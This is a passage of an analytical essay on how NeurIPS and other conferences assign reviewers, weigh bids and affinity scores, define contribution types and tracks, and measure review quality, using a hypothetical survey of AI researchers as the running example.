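Nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so none of these figures shows that the decisions improved. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh therefore ran an experiment using questions with known answers, asking 80 online workers to identify the flags of 60 countries from six regions. They used each worker's accuracy on some of a region's flags as that worker's similarity for the region's other flags. Three workers then acted as reviewers for each remaining flag, and their majority vote decided the answer. The answers were wrong 39.4% of the time with random assignment, 11.3% with the standard method of maximising total similarity, and 10.5% with PeerReview4All. PeerReview4All's gain over the standard method is small, but the researchers expect a larger one at conferences, where reviewers' expertise varies more.

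The similarities in the flag experiment also came from a direct test of what people knew, which conferences don't have. PeerReview4All doesn't check the similarities it is given. If R1's 0.5 for the forecasting paper reflects only a shared interest in AI progress, the algorithm will prioritize giving the paper a reviewer who can't judge it.

### How accurate affinity scores are

Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues tested affinity scores against researchers' own judgements. They asked 58 computer scientists to name five to ten papers they had read in the past year and to rate their expertise in reviewing each, from 1 (not qualified) to 5 (able to evaluate every aspect). This produced 477 ratings. The programs then had to predict which of two papers a researcher had reported more expertise in reviewing.

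In the easy pairs, the person had rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2. In the hard pairs, both ratings were at least 4 but differed. Random guessing would get half the pairs wrong.

| Program | Text used | Errors on easy pairs | Errors on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPMS | Title and abstract | 20% | 38% |
| TPMS | Full text | 16% | 36% |
| ELMo (general-purpose embeddings) | Title and abstract | 30% | 43% |
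| SPECTER | Title and abstract | 15% | 43% |
| SPECTER+MFR | Title and abstract | 12% | 40% |
| ACL's own program | Title and abstract | 22% | 38% |

In about one in eight easy pairs, even the best program ranked the paper the person felt unfit to judge above the one they knew well. The sample is too small to rank the programs with much confidence. For example, the 95% confidence interval for SPECTER+MFR's error rate on easy pairs runs from 6% to 19%.

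The error rates may not apply to a conference. The participants were asked to include papers that might trick the programs, which would make the test harder than usual. They were also an unusual group, since about 40% worked or studied at Carnegie Mellon University. The test compares two papers for one reviewer, whereas an area chair choosing someone to judge a survey must compare many reviewers for one paper.

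The biggest limitation for papers that borrow methods from another discipline is that 459 of the 463 papers were in computer science. Participants chose papers from their own broad research area, so the study rarely tested whether a program could distinguish a computer scientist who understands survey sampling from one who does not. Its error rates are for matching within a discipline, and they could be higher for papers with borrowed methods.

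#### Topic and method

Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues gave an example in their instructions of how matching by text can fail. A paper on the "Theory of Information Dissemination in Social Networks" shares words with the work of a specialist in information theory, the mathematics of coding and transmitting data, but the specialist may have no expertise in how news spreads among people.

Matching could fail in the same way for the survey of AI researchers. Its abstract would probably mention artificial intelligence, language models, human-level performance and the years by which respondents expect it. Those words are also common in abstracts by people who build and test models. The words that reveal the method, such as "non-response", "weighting" and "question order", may appear only in the body of the paper or in an appendix, which a program that reads only titles and abstracts would miss.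 A program trained on citations may have similar trouble, because a survey about AI cites a lot of AI papers.

If so, using the full text should help. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues found that it improved TPMS slightly, as the table shows, but the improvement was within the margin of error. Full text would help match the survey only if some reviewer's profile included papers with the same vocabulary, and former survey researchers may have left such papers out of their profiles. Authors could supply some of the missing information by stating their paper's discipline when they submit it.

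More recent work has produced larger tests, but with a less reliable measure of who is a good reviewer. *exHarmony* (2025) builds a benchmark from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, and treats a paper's own author as its best possible reviewer. A program does well if it ranks the author near the top, so nobody has to be asked about their expertise. OpenReview has tested its programs using the same idea. The exHarmony benchmark also measures how diverse the proposed reviewers are.

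Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues had already objected to this shortcut in 2023, because a program that is good at guessing who wrote a paper is not necessarily good at finding others who could judge it. The objection is particularly strong for papers that use methods from another field. If three computer scientists with no training in survey methods run a bad survey, a program scores well on the benchmark by finding people like them, who might well approve the paper.

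### Adding chance to the assignment

For its 2024 conference, NeurIPS replaced the standard method with one that assigns reviewers partly at random, mainly because of fraud. Several computer-science conferences had discovered collusion rings, groups of authors and reviewers who arrange to review one another's papers favourably. When a program always picks the highest similarity, a reviewer in such a ring can usually get a friend's paper by bidding high on it, and randomness makes the outcome harder to control.

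In the new method, called Perturbed Maximization, xᵢⱼ is no longer 0 or 1 but the probability that reviewer i gets paper j. The program maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ f(xᵢⱼ), with each xᵢⱼ between 0 and Q

under the same limits on reviewers and papers. Q is a cap on the probability of any single pair. The function f rises more and more slowly as xᵢⱼ grows, so raising a pair's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds less than raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. This spreads the probability over several reviewers of similar quality. The program then draws one complete assignment at random, in a way that respects these probabilities.

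Xu and colleagues ran both methods on the same data. The new assignment had 98% of the total similarity of the old one. No reviewer had more than a 90% chance of getting any particular paper. The number of reviewer-paper pairs that could be drawn rose from 62,916 to 191,266, which raised the number of possible reviewers per paper from about four to about twelve. The organisers also required at least as many good, moderate and acceptable matches as they could have had without the added randomness.

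The matches look good by the conference's own measure. Every assigned reviewer had either a high affinity score or a positive bid, and no one received a paper they had bid against. Xu and colleagues found no statistical difference in match quality between subject areas, but Cui and colleagues found slightly better matches in the larger areas at AAAI 2026. The 98% refers to predicted quality, which was computed from the same affinity scores and bids used to make the assignment. Xu and colleagues did not compare the reviews that resulted from the two methods.

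For a mainstream paper with dozens of suitable reviewers, the change makes little difference, because the next reviewer in line is about as good. But if only one person in the pool can judge the survey, a 90% cap means at least a 10% chance that this person won't review it. The requirement on the number of good matches doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the conference as a whole, so a good match for another paper can make up for the lost one. If the program has ranked the wrong reviewers highest, though, random assignment gives a better-qualified person lower on the list some chance of getting the paper.

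#### Estimating the effect on reviews

Randomness also lets researchers estimate how a different assignment would have turned out. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* for the 2021 TPDP workshop, with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and for AAAI 2022, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. Both venues had capped the probability of assigning a given reviewer to a given paper, at 0.5 for TPDP and 0.52 for AAAI.

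The analysis reweights existing reviews. Suppose a reviewer had a 20% chance of getting a certain paper and would have had a 40% chance under another policy. If that reviewer did get the paper, the analysis counts the review twice. Adding up all the reviews this way gives an estimate of the average quality under the other policy, without having to run that policy.

According to a summary of the results for the Peer Review Congress (2022), a conference on research into peer review, capping the probabilities reduced quality only marginally at the workshop. Giving more weight to text and less to bids would have improved quality there. At AAAI, where the analysis left bids out, the alternative weightings produced similar quality.

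This is better evidence than a comparison of similarities because it uses what happened after reviewers read the papers. However, the Peer Review Congress summary defines quality as reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence. Reviewers can be unaware of gaps in their training, so a policy could score well even if it sends surveys to the wrong people.

The method is also weakest for the reviewer-paper pairs that matter most for outside work, because a pair with no chance of being drawn has no review to reweight. Saveski and colleagues can then only bound the result, by assuming that similar pairs would produce reviews of similar quality and that quality consistently rises or falls with measures such as text similarity. A survey methodologist who has never published in machine learning may have had no chance of being assigned any paper. The second assumption is also doubtful for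 such a reviewer, because a low affinity score could go with the best review the paper could get.

### Less weight on bids

In 2025 the NeurIPS program chairs went further and relied less on bids. They had evidence of collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts, and wrote in their account of that year's reviewing that they could no longer assume "everyone was a good actor". This gave more influence to OpenReview's matching system, which compares texts. The chairs thought the change had probably introduced "different types of noise" into the reviews and made more work for them at the decision stage, but considered the trade-off worthwhile. They did not publish the new weights or measure the effect on the matches.

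The workshop results suggest that the average paper might lose little or even gain from such a change. The survey paper is less typical, because bids on it can contain information that the affinity score lacks. A reviewer who studied survey methods before moving into machine learning can recognise the method from the abstract and bid "Very High", even if their recent papers are about other topics.

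A bid may be the only link between a paper and a methodologist recruited from outside the field. Xu and colleagues found that some reviewers in 2024 received one paper or none, mostly because they had not bid or had no past work on OpenReview from which to compute affinity scores. A reviewer with no past work there could still get the survey that year by bidding "Very High" on it. This becomes harder when bids count for less, and a conference that recruits outsiders but matches on text alone may leave them with nothing to review.

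Bids can also match the survey with the wrong reviewers. Predictions about AI interest many researchers who have never designed a questionnaire, and a computer-vision specialist may bid "Very High" out of curiosity. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues warn that bids reflect willingness as well as expertise, and that reviewers bid after only a brief look at the paper. Relying less on bids would keep out some enthusiasts but also some experts. The net effect depends on how many of each bid on such papers, and NeurIPS has published no figures on this.

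NeurIPS still uses bids to match papers to reviewers. Its 2026 main-track handbook calls them "an important input", and its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) repeat the phrase for that track. Under the handbook, anyone caught colluding faces removal from the reviewing system and rejection of all their papers, and NeurIPS will inform their institutions and related conferences. These penalties leave honest specialists free to bid, but they work only if the organisers can tell a specialist's bid from a colluder's. That may be difficult in a small field, where the same few people have good reason to bid on one another's papers every year.

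In 2024 the program committee adjusted some of the software's assignments by hand, and reviewers who feel unqualified can ask to hand a paper back. The area chair then has to find a replacement, but the people at the top of a list ranked by affinity score may have the same gap in their training.

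## What reviewers are asked to reward, and the tracks with other rules

Reviewers who receive the survey paper have to rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality, whatever their training. NeurIPS (2026) explains these criteria mostly through questions in its reviewing guidelines. The table condenses those questions and adds what a survey methodologist might ask under each criterion.

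| Criterion | What NeurIPS asks | What a survey methodologist might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Is the work technically sound, with well-supported claims and appropriate methods? Are the authors honest about its weaknesses? | Do the respondents represent the field? Did the wording steer their answers? |
| Clarity | Is the paper well written and organised? Could an expert reproduce the results? | Do the authors print the whole questionnaire and say whom they invited? |
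| Significance | Will others use or build on the work? Does it handle a difficult task better than before, or provide unique data or conclusions? | Does anyone need these estimates? |
| Originality | Does the work give new insights, or new tasks, framings, metrics or methods? Is it clear how it differs from earlier work? | Did earlier surveys already answer this? |

None of these questions rules out the survey. "Unique data" describes it rather well, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality does not require an entirely new method.

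A reviewer trained in mainstream machine learning can still read the same questions more narrowly. "Technically sound" then means the proofs hold or the experiments include strong competing methods. Handling a difficult task better means scoring higher on a benchmark, and a new method means a new algorithm. Such a reviewer could find the survey competent and still give it a 1 for originality without breaking any rule.

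### What machine-learning authors present as merits

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied how authors justify their work in the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality the authors presented as desirable.

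Performance came up in 96% of the papers, typically as a measured improvement over earlier work. Generalisation came up in 89%, and usually meant performing well on several datasets or tasks. Building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%) followed. The novelty was mostly technical. Very few authors recommended a paper for applying an existing method to a new subject, or for offering a new philosophical argument or synthesis. In 68% of the papers, the authors mentioned no societal need.

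A survey has quantitative evidence and can build on past surveys, but it has no performance results to report, and its methods may be decades old.

The ranking of these values is more reliable than the individual labels. Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much more closely on which values were the most common.

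The study is only indirect evidence about reviewing. Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to persuade reviewers, so their papers show what they think reviewers want. That is plausible, but the sample has no rejected papers and only the most cited of the accepted ones. The percentages could have been the same if reviewers had accepted many surveys that nobody cited, or if few people had submitted surveys.

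*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists ten values common in computer science, which three researchers settled on after reading 100 abstracts. They include performance, novelty and efficiency, but also understanding a phenomenon and implications for society. A good survey of AI researchers could claim the last two.

### Complaints about applied work

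Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, argue that reviewers undervalue research that starts from a practical problem, such as identifying types of land cover in satellite images. They contrast such work with "methods-driven" research, whose authors design general algorithms and compare them on standard benchmarks.

They list four objections that they expect anyone who submits applied work to recognise:

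- The benchmarks are unfamiliar. Rolnick and colleagues reply that real data often has a different structure from the standard datasets, so results on those would tell the reader little.
- The work has limited applicability. This is sometimes true, but they have seen reviewers tacitly dismiss whole fields, such as agriculture or healthcare, as niche.
- The method is too simple. Simplicity may be what users need, and it can take a lot of work to achieve.
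- The paper is not innovative. Some reviewers even reason that if the method worked so well, someone would already have done it.

In *Too many AI researchers think real-world problems are not relevant*, Kerner quotes a NeurIPS review of one of her papers. The reviewer found the problem original and "highly motivating", but objected that "it is an application" of limited significance for machine learning. Kerner's example is not independent support for the paper she co-wrote with Rolnick.

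*Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, which ICML published as a position paper, lists objections that reviewers raise to applied papers. It was written by experienced researchers who know the pattern well, and the objections are specific enough to be believable. But the paper gives no count of how often reviewers raise them, and no comparison of applied papers with equally good methods-driven ones.

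Rolnick and colleagues think the problem starts when reviewers interpret reasonable guidelines as if all research were methods-driven. If they are right, rewriting the criteria may not change many decisions unless a conference also changes how reviewers read them or who the reviewers are.

The same habits can let weak work through. In a standard test, authors set aside a random part of their data and check the model on it. With data from maps or satellites, this can greatly overstate how well the model will work in a new region, because the test data may come from places right next to the training data. Specialists hold back whole regions instead. A reviewer who knows only the standard test may approve a model that fails in other regions.

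Applied machine learning is still closer to the mainstream than the survey paper, because it usually includes a model. If reviewers are impatient with land-cover maps, they may be more impatient with questionnaires, but that is a guess. Rolnick and colleagues also accept that some applied papers, particularly those that use existing techniques on a narrow problem, belong in other journals. They want every paper at a machine-learning venue to have some importance for machine learning.

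### The case for a common standard

Organisers have good reasons to want all reviewers to look for similar things. Each reviewer judges too few papers to know where the overall bar lies. Employers treat every acceptance as the same credential, which makes little sense if it means something different for each kind of paper. Authors also need to know in advance what reviewers will expect.

Another advantage of benchmarks is that nearly every reviewer in the field can check which of two programs makes fewer errors on the same data. The test is crude and authors can game it, but it catches some methods that don't work. If a conference tells reviewers to stop expecting benchmark results without giving them another test they know how to apply, they may have little to judge by except the quality of the writing, which would help bad surveys as much as good ones.

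Supporters of outside work can answer that papers can meet a common standard of rigour with different kinds of evidence. NeurIPS applies this idea to position papers, allowing many methods but promising "consistently high methodological standards". Reviewers still have to know what a high standard is for each method. The need for a common standard is therefore a weak reason to exclude surveys, but a much stronger reason not to admit them without reviewers who can judge them.

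NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) also sets out a pilot in which area chairs discuss and define core standards for their own research communities before the submission deadline. This should help subjects with enough area chairs to hold such a discussion, but survey research may well have no area chairs.

### Five contribution types

NeurIPS made a more formal change in 2026, when it introduced contribution types in its main track. All the types use the same review form, but reviewers are asked to interpret the four criteria differently for each, as the table shows.

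| Type | Main contribution | How reviewers should read the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| General | Most papers | The four criteria as they stand |
| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Correctness comes first, and a lack of experiments is no fault |
| Use-Inspired | Framing or designing an approach for a specific real-world application | The need must be real; unusual datasets are welcome; work from outside machine learning counts as prior work |
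| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too broad to validate in one paper | Claims still need strong support, and the bar for significance and originality is high |
| Negative Results | Understanding why something does not work or does not hold | The result must be surprising and have a deeper analysis behind it; the bar is again high, but authors need not offer a remedy |

When it announced the paper types, NeurIPS (2026) said it wanted to encourage a diversity of papers. Neither authors nor reviewers can change a paper's type after submission, so a badly chosen type stays with the paper until the decision.

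The types mainly rule out particular objections. If a reviewer marks down a Theory paper for having no experiments, even an area chair who knows little about the subject can point to the guidelines and discount the comment. The types help less when a reviewer misses a flaw, because the area chair then has no mistaken comment to correct.

#### Use-Inspired papers

The Use-Inspired type is the closest to what Rolnick and colleagues asked for. They wrote that originality could mean a new combination of existing methods, that reviewers should accept well-documented datasets from outside the usual benchmarks, and that authors should explain their subject to a machine-learning audience. All three points are in the NeurIPS guidelines.

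To qualify, a paper should address a need that people outside the NeurIPS community already had, rather than one invented to give a new algorithm a use. The data, the method and the measures of success should all suit the application. If a hospital cares more about whether doctors can understand a prediction than about one more percentage point of accuracy, for instance, the authors should test whether doctors can understand it.

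NeurIPS also tells reviewers to consider prior work from outside machine learning. Authors who propose a new method should compare it with the methods commonly used in the application area, as well as with basic machine-learning methods. This requirement can expose weak papers as well as protect good ones. Rolnick and colleagues note that in many satellite-imaging problems a random forest, a fairly old and simple technique, does better than well-known image-recognition systems. Readers could miss this if a paper compared an elaborate neural network only with other elaborate neural networks.

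However, a reviewer can enforce the requirement only if they know what the other field uses. A computer scientist reviewing a paper on predicting crop yields may see a comparison with one agricultural model and not know that agronomists abandoned it years ago. Rolnick and colleagues therefore wanted some of each applied paper's reviewers to have experience in its area, though they meant machine-learning researchers with that experience, not agronomists.

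Use-Inspired papers should also offer insights that guide the development of methods, which could exclude a lot of outside work. Authors may apply existing methods in a new setting, but they should then analyse why certain choices worked or failed.

#### Where a survey, an interview study or a forecast would go

The survey of AI researchers fits Use-Inspired poorly. Government planners may well already need estimates of AI progress, but the survey does not design an approach to an application, and it is hard to see which machine-learning method its results would improve. Presenting it as a contribution to the design of such surveys would mean writing a different paper.

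NeurIPS intends Concept & Feasibility for ideas that could change how people solve an important class of problems, and gives capsule networks, an experimental design for neural networks, as an example. The survey doesn't qualify just because nobody can yet validate a forecast for 2040. The survey would fit Negative Results only if it overturned a common belief, for example by showing that experts' predictions change drastically with the wording of the question, and explained why. Otherwise General is the only type left, and its reviewers apply the four criteria unchanged, with no extra guidance on surveys.

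An interview study has a better chance as a Use-Inspired paper. Suppose researchers interview forty nurses about a program that predicts which patients will get worse. They learn that the nurses ignore its warnings because they come too late to act on, so earlier predictions would be more useful, even if they were somewhat less accurate. This finding reframes a machine-learning problem around a real need, and developers can use it to decide what to change. If the researchers reported only how the nurses felt about the program, they would have more trouble showing that the paper qualifies as Use-Inspired.

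A forecasting paper that presents a model for predicting floods from river data is an obvious candidate for Use-Inspired, but one that reports people's predictions about the future of AI has the same difficulties as the survey.

To help authors choose, NeurIPS published sixteen example papers across the contribution types and the other two tracks. The two Use-Inspired examples estimate the height of forest canopies and imitate a global climate model. None of the sixteen is a survey of people, an interview study or a forecasting exercise based on human judgement, so the examples don't show which contribution type or track suits such work.

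NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many authors chose each type in 2026, or how many of those papers it accepted. The figures would be useful but hard to interpret. A low acceptance rate for Use-Inspired papers could mean that reviewers ignored the guidance, or that authors chose this type for weak papers in the hope of easier treatment. Examples of reviewers demanding standard benchmarks from Use-Inspired papers would be better evidence that they disregarded their instructions.

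### The position paper track

The position paper track invites other disciplines more openly than any other part of NeurIPS. It accepts their methods "without restriction", and authors can support their position with reasoning, experiments, or an analysis or synthesis of the literature (NeurIPS, 2026).

#### The first year

The NeurIPS position paper track began in 2025. Its chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), reported in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* that they had received 657 submissions and desk-rejected 140 (21%). They rejected papers if they had trouble understanding the argument, if the format was wrong or if the title did not reflect the argument. They checked each rejection a second time and sent a few of the papers on to review.

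The chairs also rejected many "semi-technical" papers, whose authors typically argued that everyone should adopt their new method and offered benchmark results as proof. The chairs thought that technical reviewers in another track should judge such claims. Work from outside the mainstream is usually what gets sent to the wrong reviewers, but here a track rejected mainstream papers partly because it was not the right place to assess them.

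The track accepted 40 of the 496 papers that remained after desk rejections and withdrawals, or about 8%, compared with about a quarter in the main track. NeurIPS accepted about 132 main-track papers for every position paper. NeurIPS (2025) said it had kept the number low in the pilot to give each accepted paper more attention and new formats of presentation. It also said that some excellent papers were a poor fit because they required specialised expertise, which might have limited discussion, or were too focused on technical methods. So the low rate does not show that the submissions were bad or that reviewers disliked them.

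The reviewing went badly in other ways. About 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, and the chairs had to find many emergency reviewers to get at least three reviews for each paper. Emergency reviewers are likely to be a worse match for a paper, since the chairs must choose from whoever is free that week, though NeurIPS did not report on this. The chairs had also replaced the usual rebuttal with a survey of authors and a procedure for complaints about reviewers' conduct, and some authors were frustrated that they could not discuss possible changes. Decisions came so late that some people missed the deadlines for submitting rejected papers elsewhere.

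#### The changes for 2026

The chairs for 2026 acknowledged that many people perceived a bias against technical topics. NeurIPS (2026) attributed part of this to semi-technical papers that belonged in the main track, but said it might also reflect "a reviewing pool skewed towards certain kinds of expertise".

The organisers themselves thought that reviewers' backgrounds might have affected which papers got in, this time to the disadvantage of technical papers. Any group of reviewers can favour what it knows, but this case is weak evidence of that because the chairs did not report the reviewers' disciplines or the acceptance rates for different topics. The 2025 chairs had also deliberately excluded some technical papers, which could have created the impression of bias even with a balanced pool of reviewers.

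NeurIPS made several changes in response. The track now recruits reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, which should broaden its expertise and stop people from getting a full load of papers in two tracks at once. Authors and reviewers can now discuss papers, as in the main track. Reviewers who miss the deadline can expect the chairs to withhold the reviews of their own papers, even those in a different track.

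The shared pool helps with the complaint about technical topics, since most NeurIPS reviewers come from machine learning, but it could hurt a position paper by an economist or a philosopher. If the 2025 pool contained more people from such fields, mixing it with the much larger main-track pool would make them harder to find, unless the organisers deliberately matched them with the right papers.

Authors can now state their paper's main disciplines or methods when they submit it, so that chairs can more easily allocate suitable reviewers and can track which disciplines submissions come from. Someone submitting a survey-based position paper could write "survey research", even if these words hardly appear in the abstract. The statement is optional and describes only the paper, so chairs still need to know which reviewers are trained in those disciplines or methods.

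NeurIPS also looked for area chairs from many disciplines. The rule of thumb in its call for volunteers was eight to ten peer-reviewed publications, not necessarily in machine learning, with three to five as last author. A senior survey methodologist would probably meet this. NeurIPS also generally expected at least two years' experience as a reviewer or area chair at a major machine-learning or related conference, but it allowed exceptions, and candidates could explain their case in a text box. These criteria are looser than those for main-track area chairs in 2025, though someone who had worked entirely in another discipline would still need an exception.

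*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the track enforced its rule on human writing by desk-rejecting 178 of its roughly 970 submissions and asking for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123.

#### Would it take the survey?

The position track accepts the survey's method, but the survey only reports when researchers expect machines to manage certain tasks and does not argue for a position. The authors could add a thesis, for example that universities should change how they train radiologists because most experts expect automation within fifteen years. They would then have to state it in the title and defend it, and reviewers would judge the argument as well as the data.

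They would also have to explain in up to 250 words why the paper belongs in this track. The chairs may reject papers that clearly meet the criteria of another track, and the main track lists AI for the social sciences among its topics. A survey could in principle be rejected from the main track because its reviewers see no technical contribution, and from the position track because its chairs consider it ordinary research. It is not known how often this happens.

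The track also excludes literature reviews, which people in machine learning usually call "surveys". *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* publishes surveys and gives some of them a "Survey Certification", as it did for a review of datasets and benchmarks in robotics (TMLR, 2026).

### Evaluations & Datasets, and ethics review

NeurIPS has a third track for papers on how to test AI systems and on the data used to test them. It was called Datasets & Benchmarks until 2026. The track uses the same four criteria but has eight contribution types of its own, which reviewers should treat as a guide rather than a rigid label. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that papers on the design of benchmarks or metrics do not have to beat a baseline.

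One of the eight types covers studies with human participants, such as user studies and tests of how people interact with AI systems. Reviewers should assess how rigorous the study is and whether the authors clearly describe its design and how they selected participants. These criteria are much closer to what a survey methodologist would check than anything in the main track's guidance. Authors must also document approval from an ethics board or an equivalent, and confirm that they paid all participants fairly.

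The interview study with nurses could be submitted to this track if it evaluated the program they use. So could a forecasting exercise that compared AI systems' predictions with what later happened. The survey of AI researchers is a worse fit, because it does not evaluate any system. The answers could be submitted as a dataset, but NeurIPS does not accept a dataset as an end in itself and asks which claims about evaluation the data can support. The survey also fits poorly with the rule on payment, because its respondents were unpaid.

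The other specialists NeurIPS brings in are ethics reviewers, who comment on flagged papers. According to NeurIPS (2026), they suggest how authors could reduce a paper's risks, but only the program committee decides whether to accept it. If the other reviewers misunderstand a survey, the ethics reviewers cannot prevent its rejection, and checking its sampling is not their job.

In the Evaluations & Datasets track, reviewers are supposed to call for an ethics review when they see a possible problem and do not feel confident enough to assess it. A similar rule could help with checking methods. It would let a computer-vision specialist pass questions about sampling to a methodologist, but only if the specialist suspected a problem.

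Little is known about how such advice affects decisions. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) analysed all the public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, 96 reviews of 50 papers. Another 215 papers, all rejected, had ethics reviews that were not public. Because these made up about four-fifths of the cases, nobody can tell from the public reviews how often an ethics reviewer's criticism contributed to a rejection.

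### FAccT

Authors can also submit to a conference other than NeurIPS. FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, covers the social effects of computing and draws researchers from many disciplines. In 2026 it received 985 papers and accepted 325 (33%), with 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, according to FAccT (2026).

FAccT has adapted its procedures to people from outside computer science. It accepts Word documents, whereas NeurIPS requires LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematical fields. Authors can present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, which matters in disciplines where only journal articles count. The organisers invited reviewers and area chairs from all six of the conference's focus areas, which include law and policy, and considered these areas when assigning papers.

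In 2026 FAccT also let authors revise their papers. After the first round, area chairs accepted 109 papers and invited 304 others to resubmit within three and a half weeks, with an extra page. They accepted 216 of these, or 71%, so two-thirds of the conference's papers had been resubmitted. The chance to revise could help a questionnaire study more than most papers. If a reviewer asks how people who didn't answer the questionnaire differ from those who did, the authors can add the analysis and the same reviewers can check it, whereas at NeurIPS the authors could only describe it in a reply.

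The chairs still call consistent reviewing across disciplines "an ongoing challenge". Some reviews lacked enough detail to be useful, and some authors were confused when area chairs rejected papers with positive scores. FAccT also had about 1.5 submissions per reviewer, compared with 1.1 at NeurIPS in 2025. It published the number of accepted papers in each focus area but not the number submitted, so we can't tell whether lawyers fared better or worse there than computer scientists. Even the submission numbers wouldn't settle this, because the focus areas are topics, and a computer scientist could write a paper on law and policy.

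FAccT would not suit every outside paper. A survey about the harms of automated hiring would fit its subject, but one about when AI will write good novels might not. Authors who published there would also reach a different audience, and a hiring committee that counts NeurIPS papers may not count a FAccT paper.

### Do separate routes let outside work in?

Rolnick and colleagues welcome the Datasets & Benchmarks track as a venue for new tasks drawn from applications, and they value workshops and smaller conferences where applied researchers meet. But they warn that pushing applied work into narrower venues could isolate it from people in machine learning who would find it useful, and they hope some special tracks will eventually become obsolete.

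A separate track can make it easier to justify excluding papers from the main track. A reviewer who dislikes a paper without a model can say that it belongs in the other track, instead of having to argue that it is not good enough. This sounds kinder and needs less evidence, and it is sometimes correct. The contribution types carry less of this risk because a Use-Inspired paper stays in the main track and earns the same credential as any other paper there.

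To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to compare how many outside papers were submitted to the main track, and how many were accepted, before and after a new track opened. NeurIPS has not published these figures. The position track's new question about disciplines would provide some of the data, but the main track would need the same question.

Judging by the rules alone, some kinds of outside work have gained more than others. Papers that argue for a policy or evaluate an AI system with human participants can now be submitted under suitable criteria, although the route for policy arguments admitted only 40 papers in its first year. Surveys that only report what experts believe have gained very little, because they must still be submitted as General papers in the main track, where the reviewers may never have judged a survey before.

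## Review quality and the effect of reviewer expertise

If the survey of AI researchers goes to the main track as a General paper, all its reviewers may be specialists in subjects such as computer vision. The harm depends on how much worse their reviews are than a survey methodologist's would be, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of reviews.

### Asking people to rate reviews

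The usual way to measure review quality is to ask area chairs, and sometimes authors, what they think of the reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether such ratings are trustworthy. They collected 24,638 ratings from authors, reviewers and area chairs, covering 9,870 reviews at NeurIPS 2022. Participants scored each review overall on a seven-point scale and judged whether the reviewer understood the paper, covered everything required, supported their claims and offered constructive feedback.

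As part of the study, Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on review length. They padded ten reviews of ten papers, for example by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the summary under another heading, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then gave 458 people, none of whom had handled the papers, either an original review or a padded one. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on average. Their marks for coverage rose most, by 0.83 on a five-point scale, although they covered nothing new. Padding seemed to raise area chairs' scores a little less than reviewers' (0.39 points against 0.58), but only 124 area chairs took part.

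Authors have a more obvious bias. They rated reviews recommending rejection of their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, even after the researchers controlled for the reviews' length and for their quality as judged by others. So when authors in the survey call a negative review incompetent, they may be right, but they would probably have disliked a competent rejection too. Raters who judged the same review disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as NeurIPS reviewers disagree about papers.

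Ratings of reviews still carry some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which researchers wrote a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws and sent it out for review. Journal editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws. But an editor can credit a reviewer only for flaws the editor recognises, so an area chair who knows little about surveys could give top marks to a long, courteous review that misses a biased sample.

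### Has review quality declined?

Many researchers believe that reviews have got worse as conferences have grown. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, tested this with public reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review. They measured six features of each review's text. They did not use human ratings, which are biased and hard to collect for old reviews, or later citations of the papers, which also depend on how fashionable a topic is.

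| What a good review should have | Simpler measure | Measure that relies on a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Length in characters | Number of separate points |
| Suggestions that authors can act on | Number of requests to the authors | How easily authors could act on the criticisms |
| Grounding in the paper | Number of references to sections, figures, pages or lines | How clearly the criticisms concern specific parts of the paper |

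The researchers took a random sample of 1,000 reviews from nearly every year of each venue, put the six measures on a common scale and averaged them. The median score went up and down but showed no consistent decline, and neither did the scores of the best and worst tenths of reviews. The median rose at ICLR in 2021 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025, though perhaps by too little to matter in practice. The highest-scoring review was ten pages long, and the paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. The reviewer who wrote the lowest-scoring one rated the paper just on the side of acceptance and wrote only "I will add it tomorrow", but never added anything.

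The researchers checked the measure against human judgements of 100 reviews and found correlations between 0.5 and 0.8. That is good enough to compare large groups of reviews but not to identify individual bad ones, and Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against that use.

NeurIPS reviews from before 2021 are not publicly available, so an earlier decline would not show up in the data. Most of the later reviews are of accepted papers, but the shortage of reviews of rejected papers may not matter much. At ICLR, which publishes both, the median score was 0.24 for accepted papers and 0.23 for rejected ones.

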